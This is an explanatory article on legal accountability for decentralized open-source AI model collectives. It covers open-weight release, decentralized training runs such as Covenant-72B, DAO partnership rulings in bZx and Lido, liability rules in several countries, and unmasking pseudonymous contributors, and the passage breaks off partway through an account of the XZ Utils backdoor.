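# Holding decentralized open-source AI collectives accountable when no company stands behind the model

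## What a model collective is and where responsibility gets lost

A model collective is a group of people or institutions that trains or releases an AI model together, without a company that owns the work. The members may be volunteers on a chat server, researchers at many universities, or strangers whom a blockchain network pays in tokens. Such groups have published large language models since 2021, and outsiders download the models, adapt them and sell services that run on them. If a collective's model does harm, there may be only a list of usernames to pursue, whereas a company has an address, a bank account and a legal department.

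When responsibility is unclear, a regulator with a duty to enforce the law may not know whom to contact, and an injured person with a good claim may have no obvious defendant. Organizers who want to comply may not know which rules apply or which of them has to sign the required forms.

Part of the difficulty exists even when every participant is a company. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced the links among about 9,700 organizations and noted that responsibility and liability fragment when many of them jointly build and deploy a system. Their map covers only organizations, while a collective also includes people who belong to none or whose employer never agreed to take part.

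### Weights, release and fine-tuning

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines without help from the people who trained it. Releasing a model openly means publishing this file, usually on a hosting site such as Hugging Face and sometimes also by peer-to-peer download, in which users pass pieces of the file directly to one another.

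Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, which changes how the model behaves. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) gives the example of a designer who fine-tunes an image model on a few pictures to produce architectural visuals in their own style. A more troubling example in the paper is GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber made by fine-tuning an open language model on posts from an internet forum and then uploaded to Hugging Face for anyone to download. Hugging Face later blocked the downloads, but people who already had copies kept them.

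For the same reason, nobody can recall a released model. In discussing a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, points out that developers who have published a model's weights cannot enforce safeguards on users, patch the copies in circulation or prevent harmful uses. A carmaker can write to registered owners about a fault, but a model's publisher does not know who has the model, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to download it. A court order to stop distribution can therefore reduce future copying but does little about copies already made, so accountability depends more on duties that apply before release and on compensation afterwards.

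### Five kinds of group

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server on Discord, where a few programmers set out to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3. Volunteers wrote the code, Google donated computing time, and in 2021 the group released GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. During those years no registered organization was responsible for the work, only the individuals who did it. The organizers set up a non-profit institute in 2023.

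BigScience was larger and more formally organized, but it was not a legal entity. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project, which involved more than a thousand researchers from several hundred institutions. In 2022 they released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that they had trained on a French public supercomputer. Hugging Face, the universities and the French research bodies that supplied the machine were all legal persons, and a claimant would have had to show which of them was responsible for what.

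LAION, which publishes training datasets and some models, registered as an association in Germany, so it can own property, sue and be sued in its own name. This gave people an organization to complain to. Nobel and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a widely used open training dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset and later published a cleaned version, but it could do nothing about copies that others had already made. Claimants have since sued both LAION and EleutherAI.

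Networks that pay participants in tokens are harder to classify. The company Nous Research set up one called Psyche. Another company, Covenant AI, ran its Templar project on Bittensor, a blockchain network that divides its work among "subnets" and pays people who supply computing power. Covenant AI was behind Templar but did not control the network that paid the participants, and it left Bittensor in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant's subnets and still effectively controlled the three-person group whose signatures authorize network upgrades. Steeves did not address the allegations, but wrote that the episode would produce subnets that "run headless and as true commodities".

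Subnet 3, Covenant's old place on the network, soon produced another model. For 70 days in the summer of 2026, anonymous or pseudonymous "miners" competed to improve a shared model using whatever data and methods they liked. A new version replaced the old one only if it scored reliably better at predicting text. The model's description, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, lists 2,163 such contests and 203 replacements. It does not name the 12 datasets in the shared pool or their licences, and it documents no safety training. The suggested citation lists four human authors, including Steeves, and gives their institution as "Bittensor Subnet 3 (Teutonic)", a subnet rather than a company. For the planned successor, the account greyAll published *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, an untrained starting file with about 110 billion parameters, without naming any person.

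In other cases, an individual fine-tunes someone else's model under a pseudonym. In 2023 a seller with the handle "Last" offered WormGPT on a hacking forum. According to Nobel and colleagues, criminals used it to write malware and convincing phishing emails. The seller had built it on GPT-J, a model that EleutherAI's volunteers had released two years earlier. In one sense this case is simple, because one human being was responsible for the tuning and every human being is a legal person. The difficulty was identifying the seller, but the security journalist Brian Krebs soon published an interview with the Portuguese programmer behind the handle.

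Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who fine-tune image models out of personal interest, including a hair designer, a physiotherapist and several engineers. They broadly supported rules against explicit harm, but they had no clear way to verify that a model was safe and did not know how responsibility was divided between themselves and the makers of the base model. The norms of their online communities guided them more than the hosting sites' written policies did.

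### How strangers train one model

Training normally takes place in a single data centre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to update one another several times a second. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters by the ordinary method would take about 5,000 years at a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

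The way round it is to communicate rarely and send very little. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how Covenant AI did this on Bittensor, with participants who needed nobody's permission to join:

1. Each participant, or "peer", downloads the current weights and a share of the training text.
2. The peer trains its own copy alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
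3. The peer works out how far its weights have moved. It keeps only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, rounds them coarsely and carries the remainder over to later rounds. The upload shrinks by a factor of more than 146.
4. The peer puts the result in a cloud storage account that the other participants can read.
5. A program called a validator tests a sample of the submissions by checking whether the model predicts text better with them than without them. It penalizes a peer whose submission helps more on random text than on the text that peer was supposed to use, since this suggests copying. It then selects at most 20 submissions.
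6. All peers download the selected submissions, average them and apply the average to their weights. They now hold identical models and start the next round.

If *R* selected peers each send a compressed change Δ, the new weights are θ(new) = θ(old) − α × (sum of the Δs) / *R*, where α sets the size of the step. This averaging matters legally because, after thousands of rounds, nobody can identify the part of the model that a particular donor made, although the network's records may still show which account took part in which round.

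At least 70 participants trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About 17 of them contributed in an average round. The true total may be higher, because Lidin and colleagues counted network identities, which can change hands. The organizers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the participants were not hobbyists with gaming computers.

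It is the largest run by unrelated participants, open to anyone, for which all three figures are public. Larger distributed runs exist, but under different conditions. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes one at the scale of 100 billion parameters, but open participation is still a later goal. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved participants. Its INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to generate practice answers for an existing model, and the company trained INTELLECT-3 centrally.

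| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 nodes at once | approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | — | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | at least 70 | anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes | anyone |

Pluralis-8B, the last row, used a different design, which *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model was split into seven stages, and each contributor's machine, usually with a consumer graphics card, held only one, so no participant ever had the complete weights. Over 40 days there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The company Pluralis was still in charge of the run. It hosted the service that admitted each machine and assigned it a stage, and its other services monitored the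 run and saved its progress.

The Covenant run also had a centre of this kind. When progress stalled late in training, Lidin and colleagues reduced the step size α from 1 to 0.65, and after the run they fine-tuned the model themselves, offline, into a chat version. Decisions about a model are shared less widely than the computation. The people who choose the data, change the settings and publish the file are therefore a better place to start looking for a responsible person than the people who lend the processors.

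Covenant-72B is well behind the frontier. By a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest earlier internet runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³, which is about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a standard test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) described it as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned by 2026. An open project with an organization and a rich donor can do more. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run that uses computing power from a single foundation and, by the same rule of thumb, needs about five times as many operations as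 Covenant-72B.

The gap between decentralized and frontier training may narrow. Epoch AI found that the computing power in decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training, but it doubted that such projects could gather enough hardware to catch up this decade. Regulators have some reason to care whether they do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres are an attractive lever for governing AI because they are easy to detect and few organizations own them. An injured person has less reason to care, because a model can be misused even if it is far behind the frontier, as GPT-J was when someone turned it into WormGPT.

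### Liability, compliance and who can pay

Two kinds of obligation matter here, liability and compliance duties. Liability is the obligation to pay for harm, and it normally takes an injured person to claim it and a court to order it. Compliance duties apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. They include documenting the training data, notifying users, testing for safety and reporting incidents, and a regulator enforces them with orders and fines. If a law required the publisher of Teutonic-I to identify its training data, the missing dataset names would breach that law even if no one was harmed. A collective could also file every document on time and still release a model that causes a loss.

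An obligation has to attach to a legal person, meaning a human being or a registered body that can hold duties and property and can sue and be sued in its own name. A Discord server is not a legal person. If the law does not treat the group itself as a defendant, the claimant must sue its members, and how much each can be made to pay depends on how the law divides the debt. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of the liable members, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each member owes only their own share.

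Suppose five people are liable for $900,000 in equal shares, and only one of them has any money. Under several liability, the claimant collects $180,000 from that person and loses the rest. Under joint and several liability, the solvent member pays the full $900,000 and is left with claims for $180,000 against each of the other four, who cannot pay. Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they have no assets or no presence within the court's reach, so that a judgment against them is worth nothing in practice. Even a rich donor may be judgment-proof if they are pseudonymous and live in an unknown country.

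### The example collective

An invented collective with no registered entity makes it easier to compare the rules of different countries. Five maintainers hold the release keys, the credentials needed to publish a new version under the project's name. Forty named contributors have supplied code, data or testing but cannot publish releases. Another 200 people have donated computing power under pseudonyms. The group's treasury consists of tokens worth $200,000.

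It has released one model, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, which is close in size to Covenant-72B. By the same rule of thumb, training took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, which can be compared with the compute thresholds in EU law. People can download the file from a hosting site or peer-to-peer. The hosting site could delete its copy, but no single company can shut down the peer-to-peer download.

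A claimant has lost $900,000 and blames the model. Even if a court awarded her the entire $200,000 treasury, she would have to seek the other $700,000 from individuals or other companies. The treasury could also lose value. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours of Covenant AI's departure, and a fall of that size would reduce what she could collect by $30,000.

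## Deciding whether the group itself can be sued

The claimant's lawyer first has to decide whom to name as the defendant. The collective is the obvious choice because it holds the treasury, but the law may not recognize it as a defendant. How the law classifies the group also determines whether members owe what the treasury cannot cover. The leading American cases come from California, where a lawyer would ask four questions in this order:

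1. Is there a registered entity that runs the project? If so, the claimant sues that entity and normally cannot reach the people behind it.
2. If not, do two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners? Under section 16202(a) of the California Corporations Code they are then a general partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Each partner is jointly and severally liable for its debts.
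3. If not, have two or more people joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose? Under section 18035 they are then an unincorporated association. The claimant can sue it by name, but if its main purpose is not profit, the members do not owe its debts merely because they belong to it.
4. If not, only individuals remain, and the claimant has to prove what each of them did.

A group can be both a partnership and an association, because section 18035 also covers groups organized for profit. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* gives one DAO as an example. The federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) treated it as an unincorporated association in 2022, and a court allowed a claim against it as a general partnership in 2023.

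Nobody has to sign anything for either label to apply, and Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* explains that people can create an unincorporated association inadvertently. Federal courts usually follow the law of the state they sit in when deciding whether such a group can be sued. Even if state law doesn't allow it, the federal rules of procedure let a claimant sue the group as an association to enforce a federal right. An American court is therefore unlikely to reject a claim just because the collective never registered, but it is much less certain that the claimant can reach the members' own money.

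### Token holders as partners in bZx

The bZx Protocol was software for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed funds. A company controlled it until August 2021, when the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed it to the bZx DAO, whose members voted with BZRX tokens. Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be nothing they could do "because we've given it all to the community".

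That November a hacker emailed one of the developers a Word document containing hidden malware, which gave the hacker a private key that controlled users' funds on two of the three blockchains the protocol ran on. About $55 million disappeared. The DAO offered victims replacement tokens, plus "debt tokens" that it would buy back over time. According to the victims, full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen users who had together lost $1.7 million sued for negligence, arguing that everyone holding BZRX tokens was a partner and owed the whole amount.

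In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California applied the statutory definition of a partnership element by element. The defendants did not seem to dispute that token holders were an association of two or more persons, or that the lending and trading products were a business for profit, but they did dispute co-ownership. On that element, the court relied on the token holders' power to propose and vote on hiring, policy and spending, and to distribute the treasury among themselves, as a company pays a dividend.

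The defendants objected that the votes covered only a narrow set of technical settings and that nobody had agreed to bear losses. The court replied that a partner may control only part of a business, and that people who agree to share profits also agree to share losses unless they say otherwise. The defendants then argued that exposing every token holder to unlimited liability would radically expand partnership law. This did not persuade the court either, because the founders could have registered the DAO as a limited liability company but chose not to.

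Kistner and two investment firms, Hashed and AGE, stayed in the case because the plaintiffs alleged that they had taken part in decisions, which only token holders could do. The court dismissed the claims against bZeroX, which had created the protocol, and Leveragebox, which operated the trading platform. Both companies belonged to the founders, but nothing in the complaint suggested that either one held tokens or helped manage the DAO.

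### The defence that Lido was only software

Lido pools people's Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and uses it as the deposit the network requires from those who verify transactions. It passes on 90% of the rewards, pays 5% to the verifiers and keeps 5%, or roughly $50 million a year based on figures in the lawsuit. Holders of its LDO token vote on how to run it.

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO tokens on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. In December he sued Lido DAO and four investment firms that he said were its partners, arguing that the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered. The four firms had offices in California. One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus, another in an Australian island territory and a third at an unknown address.

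Lido DAO did not respond to the lawsuit at first. A proposal on its forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO* (2024), then warned token holders that the court might rule against them by default. It asked them to give a Delaware company, Dolphin CL, up to 200,000 DAI (a token meant to hold the value of a dollar) to argue that Lido DAO was not a partnership or any other legal entity. It noted that the alleged partners did not know who one another were. It also acknowledged that if Lido DAO responded, Samuels might argue that a group able to take part in a lawsuit must be a legal person. The proposal passed with 51.2 million tokens in favour, about 5% of the billion the founders had created.

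According to Judge Vince Chhabria's summary in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (Chhabria, 2024), a case in the federal court in San Francisco, Dolphin argued that Lido is a set of open-source programs on a public blockchain and that anyone can run a copy. Dolphin said Lido DAO is one more program, so it cannot own anything, employ anyone or appear in court.

Chhabria answered that the complaint described "an entity run by people", which made decisions by vote, kept its share of the rewards in a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. Dolphin said that the votes were only polls and that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity. The judge found the point about employees circular. He added that even if anyone could run a copy of the software, Samuels was suing the people who operated this one. Chhabria remarked that the investment firms lacked "the audacity" to make Dolphin's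 argument themselves.

They argued instead that Lido did not look like a partnership, because new partners normally need the consent of all existing partners and anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria replied that these are default rules that partners can change by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that the founders had evidently set Lido up to work differently. Samuels also did not need to show an agreement to share profits, since California treats profit-sharing as evidence of a partnership and not a requirement.

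Some of the founders had incorporated companies in the British Virgin Islands to run a website. Those companies disclaimed control of Lido in their legal documents, so they did not count as the organization behind it. A foundation that pays for a collective's servers but disclaims any say over its models could likewise fail to count as the organization behind the collective.

Samuels did not claim that every token holder was a partner, only those able to participate meaningfully in running the business. Chhabria therefore went through the allegations against each investor:

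| Investor | Tokens bought | Alleged part in running Lido | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million, a tenth of the supply | guided development, wrote code and sometimes audited it | stayed in the case |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million worth | announced that it would take part in governance and expressed a view at least once | stayed in the case |
| Dragonfly | $25 million worth, then more | voted for Lido to sell it more tokens and looked forward to "being more active in governance" | stayed in the case, though it was a closer call |
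| Robot Ventures | an unknown part of a sale of 30 million | none, though one of its founders had praised Lido | out of the case |

Lido had described Robot Ventures as a strategic partner, but Samuels did not allege in the complaint that the firm had done anything except buy tokens. Samuels can ask to bring the firm back into the case if evidence of a more active role emerges.

The case has moved slowly since then. Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* records that the law firm Susman Godfrey asked in January 2025 to help lead the case for the investors. In September 2025 the court held that the request to move the dispute to private arbitration came too late, according to Duane Morris' *Key Crypto Class Action Trends* (2025). A month later a federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about the alleged partners of another DAO, as Mealey's *9th Circuit* (2025) reports. Those rulings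 concerned where the investors' claims would be heard and left open whether either DAO was a partnership.

### How far the rulings reach

Both courts were ruling on defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, the judge must accept the alleged facts and decide only whether they make the claim plausible. Neither court heard witnesses or found that a DAO was a partnership. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* says that the early stage of the bZx case "cautions against hasty inferences", and the same caution applies to the Lido case.

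The Lido order alarmed the cryptocurrency industry. Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, wrote that "any DAO participation (even posting in a forum)" could now make members liable for one another's actions. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* quoted him but did not mention in the same passage that his firm was a defendant. DL News quoted a commentator, Van der Heyden, who called this kind of reaction "overblown".

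The order supports Van der Heyden on forum posts. Robot Ventures had bought tokens and its founder had publicly praised the project, but that was not enough. Andreessen Horowitz's single opinion on governance did count against it, but alongside a $70 million stake and an announcement that it would take part. Chhabria also said that LDO holders do not automatically become partners. The bZx ruling is more alarming because the court accepted a theory under which anyone holding a token was a partner.

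In its paper *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine objects that a complaint can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging that an investor intended to take an active role, which the investor cannot disprove until later. Defendants who lose the motion often settle to avoid the cost of handing over documents and giving evidence, so a volunteer might pay something even if a trial would have cleared them.

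Scholars disagree about whether partnership is the right category. Carla Reyes, a law professor, argued in *If Rockefeller Were a Coder* (2019) that participants in the partnership debate had overlooked a better fit for some DAOs, the business trust, in which trustees hold property for investors' benefit. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, accepts that the three investors' prominent roles made the allegations against them sufficient, but does not see how a court would distinguish them from all the other token holders with a vote. He adds that people would hesitate to buy tokens if that could make them liable for old debts.

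California law removes part of that risk, because someone who joins a partnership is not personally liable for obligations it incurred before they joined. Chhabria mentioned this rule but deferred deciding how it affects the Lido investors. Goldman's question about where to draw the line is still unanswered. It also matters outside California, because about 80% of US states and territories have a version of the same partnership act, according to Harris Sliwoski's *The DAO of Joint Liability*.

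### When a volunteer project becomes a business

A model collective could borrow Dolphin's argument and say that its model is only a file, which anyone can copy and nobody can sue. The answer would be much the same as in Lido, that the claimant is suing the people who chose the data, approved the release and control the treasury. But Lido operates a service every day and takes a fee from it, whereas some collectives publish a file and then stop, which is harder to describe as carrying on a business.

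Most volunteer projects also fail the test because they do not seek profit. EleutherAI's early volunteers gave their work away and had no revenue to divide. They had still joined by consent for a common purpose, so a court could have treated them as an unincorporated association. A project that receives money can pass the test, depending on who gets the money and why.

Token rewards are the least settled case. Under section 16202(c)(3), anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is presumed to be a partner, unless the share is paid as wages or an independent contractor's fee. A participant who receives tokens for each useful batch of training work looks more like a contractor, and this probably describes many of the people who supplied processors to Covenant-72B. But if the same tokens carry votes over a treasury that collects customers' fees, their holders look much more like the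 token holders in bZx, even if they earned their tokens by working.

The same network paid the miners behind Teutonic-I, but they competed against one another, so a claimant would struggle to show that they had agreed to run a business together. She would do better to look for the people who controlled the network's money or could change its rules.

A project that charges for access is a business in the ordinary sense, though not necessarily one run for profit. Section 18020 allows a non-profit association to trade and spend the surplus on its purposes, so a collective that puts its fees into the next training run can still be non-profit. If the maintainers divide the surplus among themselves, they are probably partners.

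Members of a collective may be partners even before they divide any profit. Lido had not yet paid out any profit when Samuels sued, but its plan to do so was enough at that stage. The *Amended Complaint* filed by his lawyers (Harrow, Crooks, Lieberman and colleagues, 2024) took some of its evidence from what the project's own people had written. A member of Lido's treasury committee had compared tokens to equity in a start-up and told holders that "you own the company". A maintainer who talks up the token price on Discord could give a claimant the same kind of evidence.

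Grants are usually safer because a foundation that donates computing power receives no profit, and a salary paid from a grant is payment for work. A funder that gets tokens or a share of future revenue in return is closer to an investor. If it also votes on releases, its position starts to resemble Paradigm's.

Control matters as well as money. Under Samuels's theory, the example collective's five maintainers are the most likely partners because they decide what the group releases. A contributor who fixes bugs and comments on plans has influence but no power to decide. The 200 donors of computing power have even less influence, unless the collective gives them voting tokens.

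### The shield for members of non-profit associations

If the collective is a non-profit association, then under section 18605 a member, director, officer or agent is not liable for its debts solely because of that position. The claimant can still sue the association and collect from its property, including the treasury. The association doesn't have to register for this protection to apply, so volunteers may have it without knowing.

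Under section 18620, the protection does not cover people whose own wrongful conduct causes an injury, whether or not they were acting for the group. It would not protect a maintainer who ignored a warning and released a dangerous model, while a contributor who only translated the documentation would face little risk of liability. The claimant must prove her case against each person separately, which is far more work than proving that a partnership exists and then collecting from the richest partner.

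A member can become liable for a contract by accepting responsibility for it in writing, or by signing it without disclosing that they are acting for the association. A maintainer who rents servers in their own name owes the rent, even if the collective has privately promised to cover it. Courts can also disregard the liability shield if someone uses the association as a front for their own affairs, much as they can with a company.

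The Uniform Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act of 1996 and its 2008 revision, both model laws for the states, give similar protection. Under both, the association is a legal entity separate from its members, and membership alone does not make a person liable for its contracts or wrongs. States including Texas and Delaware adopted the 1996 act, and Wyoming has since created a form of nonprofit association for DAOs, the DUNA.

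In states without such a statute, members who authorized or took part in a transaction may be liable for the resulting obligations. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023), written after the CFTC won a judgment against bZx's successor, Ooki DAO, warns that courts in these states might treat an association as a general partnership and hold its members personally liable. When members live in many states and countries, they cannot be sure which rules a court will apply. The Lido case does not resolve that uncertainty, because no one asked the judge to apply any law other than California's.

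### English and German law

In England, an unincorporated association has no legal personality, so a claimant generally cannot sue it as if it were a company. She can instead sue the individuals responsible, or ask the court to let one or more members represent others with the same interest. If the members run a business together with a view to profit, they are a partnership under the Partnership Act 1890, and all of them are liable for wrongs committed in the course of the business.

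A shared interest is not enough to make a group an unincorporated association. In a 1982 tax case about the Conservative Party's funds, the Court of Appeal looked for mutual obligations among members and rules on who controls the organization and its money. It held that the party did not qualify because no contract linked all its members. A Discord server with no constitution might fail for the same reason. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, studied DAOs in 2024 and concluded that some may be partnerships and others unincorporated associations, depending on how each is organized.

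Contract and agency law determine who is liable on an English unincorporated association's contract. The person who signed is usually liable, together with anyone who authorized the signature, often the committee. An ordinary member normally risks no more than their subscription. Someone who is injured can sue whoever caused or authorized the injury. The UK Supreme Court accepted in 2012 that the association itself can also be liable for wrongs its members commit on its behalf, which may allow the injured person to recover from its funds.

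German courts let claimants sue an unregistered association by name. Since January 2024, section 54 of the Civil Code has applied most of the rules for registered associations to unregistered ones that do not aim to run a business, so their members' private assets are generally safe. Unregistered associations that do aim to run a business fall under partnership law, which makes their members personally liable.

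Even in a non-business association, anyone who enters into a transaction in its name is personally liable for it, and people who do so together are jointly and severally liable. If two maintainers of an unregistered German collective order $50,000 of computing time in its name, the supplier can demand the full amount from either. The rule covers only transactions, so a stranger harmed by the model would have to rely on ordinary tort law. A downloader might argue that accepting the model's licence was a transaction with whoever published it, but it is far from clear that a court would agree. The question does not arise for LAION because it is registered.

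### What the example collective would owe

Suppose first that the example collective sells access to its model and that the five maintainers plan to share the income. A California court finds that they are a partnership and that the partnership owes the claimant $900,000. She should have sued the maintainers by name as well, because a judgment against a partnership is not by itself a judgment against its partners. *Texas Court Rules Against Unresponsive Crypto DAO* (Corso, 2025) illustrates the risk of suing only the group. A judge ruled by default against a decentralized exchange that had ignored a summons posted online, but it remained unclear who would pay.

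The claimant normally has to exhaust the partnership's assets first, so she takes the $200,000 treasury. She can then collect the remaining $700,000 from any one maintainer. Each maintainer's equal share would be $140,000, so one who pays the full amount can claim $560,000 from the other four, if they can be found and have the money. If one of the five joined after the partnership incurred the debt, that person is not personally liable for it, and each of the other four has an equal share of $175,000.

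If the collective had also given voting tokens to its 40 contributors, a court following the bZx ruling might count 45 partners. Each partner's equal share would fall to about $15,600, but the claimant could still pursue any one of them for the full $700,000. She would choose someone with a house and a known address, and that could be a contributor who had voted only on the model's name.

Now suppose the collective gives its model away and spends whatever it receives on research. As a non-profit association, it owes the same $900,000, but the claimant gets only the $200,000 in its treasury and nothing from the members merely because they belong to it. To recover any of the other $700,000, she has to prove that particular people were at fault.

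American procedure lets her plead both theories at the outset. Chhabria noted that Lido might still be open to suit as an unincorporated association even if it was not a partnership. Her lawyer would probably allege a partnership first, because that would let her seek the maintainers' own money, and an unincorporated association as a fallback.

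## Finding the people, serving papers and collecting a judgment

The claimant's lawyer can draft a complaint against a partnership or an association, but needs names to pursue it. Even a suit against the group requires someone to receive the papers, and at the start the claimant may have only a project name, some usernames and a download page.

### Records that point to a person

Open projects do much of their work in public, so a plaintiff can read some of the useful records without a court's help. Companies hold the rest and will usually release them only in response to a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence that a court can enforce.

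| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commit history (the log of changes to the code) | which account proposed or approved each change | users type in the author's name and email themselves, so anyone can enter someone else's |
| Signing key | that someone with the private key approved a particular file | maintainers share keys, and thieves steal them |
| Hosting account | who could upload or delete the weights | several people may use one login, or a script may do the uploading |
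| Domain registration | who pays for the project's web address | registrars usually hide the name from the public, and the payer may have left the project years ago |
| Treasury signatories | which digital wallets approved a payment, and when | one person can hold several wallets, and a signatory may only be carrying out a vote |
| Chat administrators | who could admit, silence or expel members | a moderator may have no say over releases |

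The bZx hacker had the developer's private key, so a signature made with it would have looked just like the developer's. Several records that agree are safer evidence than a signature alone. If a release carries a maintainer's signature, the host's log shows an upload from the same maintainer's account, and that person announced the release in the chat a few minutes later, a forger would have had to fake all three. The records also have to cover the day of the release, because a list of current administrators may include people who joined later.

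Crypto wallets have no names attached, but the large exchanges that turn tokens into dollars check their customers' identity documents. If a maintainer ever moved a payment from the treasury to an account at one of these exchanges, a plaintiff may be able to get the maintainer's identity documents by subpoenaing the exchange.

### Unmasking a username in court

If the records lead only to a username, the claimant can sue "John Doe", a placeholder for someone whose name she does not yet know. In an American federal court the process usually goes like this:

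1. She files a complaint that describes Doe by username and by what Doe did.
2. She asks the judge for permission to gather evidence early. Normally the parties must first meet to plan the case, which is impossible with an unknown defendant.
3. She sends a subpoena to the hosting site or chat platform, which may have an email address, payment details and the network addresses from which Doe logged in.
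4. The platform normally warns the user, who can ask the court to block the subpoena without giving a name.
5. If she gets only a network address, she sends another subpoena to the internet provider that assigned it.
6. She replaces "John Doe" with the real name and has the papers delivered.

A network address may not identify the person who used it. A VPN relays a user's traffic through its own machines, so sites see the VPN's address instead of the user's, and the VPN may keep no logs. The address may also belong to a university or a shared house. Under the federal Stored Communications Act, platforms can give a private litigant account details and login records but not the contents of private messages. The litigant would have to get those from the people who wrote or received them.

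A user who objects to being identified can invoke the First Amendment, which protects anonymous speech. American courts have developed tests for when to order a speaker identified, mostly in defamation cases. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a software company wanted the names of people who had criticized it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court required the company to try to notify the posters, quote the exact statements it objected to, and produce evidence for every element of its claim. The judge then had to weigh the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. Dendrite lost because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

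The Delaware Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), in which a town councilman wanted to know who had insulted him on a local website. The court kept the notice requirement but dropped the separate weighing step. A plaintiff must still produce enough evidence to survive a request for judgment without a trial, but only on points within the plaintiff's control. That limit would matter to the claimant because she can document her $900,000 loss and what the model did, but cannot prove what a maintainer knew until she learns who the maintainer is.

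A judge might not apply either test to her case, since she objects to a release and not to an opinion. American courts have treated source code as speech, but they haven't settled whether model weights count. In file-sharing cases, judges have found only a slight speech interest in anonymous copying and have ordered disclosure fairly readily. A maintainer who published the weights with a political manifesto would have a better speech argument than one who sold access to them.

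Courts faced a similar conflict when patients caught HIV from donated blood and wanted to know who had given it. In 1987 Florida's Supreme Court refused to let a man who had received 51 units of blood obtain the donors' names, partly because it feared that people would stop donating. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld an order that let a plaintiff question an infected donor without learning the donor's name. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares donated code with donated blood to argue that contributors should face tort liability. A judge could similarly let the claimant's lawyer send written questions to a code contributor while keeping the contributor's name under seal, at least until the answers show whether the contributor did anything wrong. But a collective, unlike a blood bank, may know its contributors only by username.

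### The XZ Utils contributor whom nobody identified

XZ Utils is a data-compression tool included in almost every installation of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it alone as an unpaid hobby. Choi recounts that in 2021 an account called JiaT75, using the name Jia Tan, began to contribute and slowly earned trust. The next year other pseudonymous accounts, including "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", pressed Collin to hand over control. In January 2023 he gave JiaT75 permission to change the code directly.

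More than a year later, in February 2024, JiaT75 released an update that looked routine but contained a hidden backdoor, which would let an outsider get into other people's computers. Major Linux distributors were preparing to pass it on. Andres Freund, an engineer with no role in the project, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to XZ. He raised the alarm before the update spread widely.

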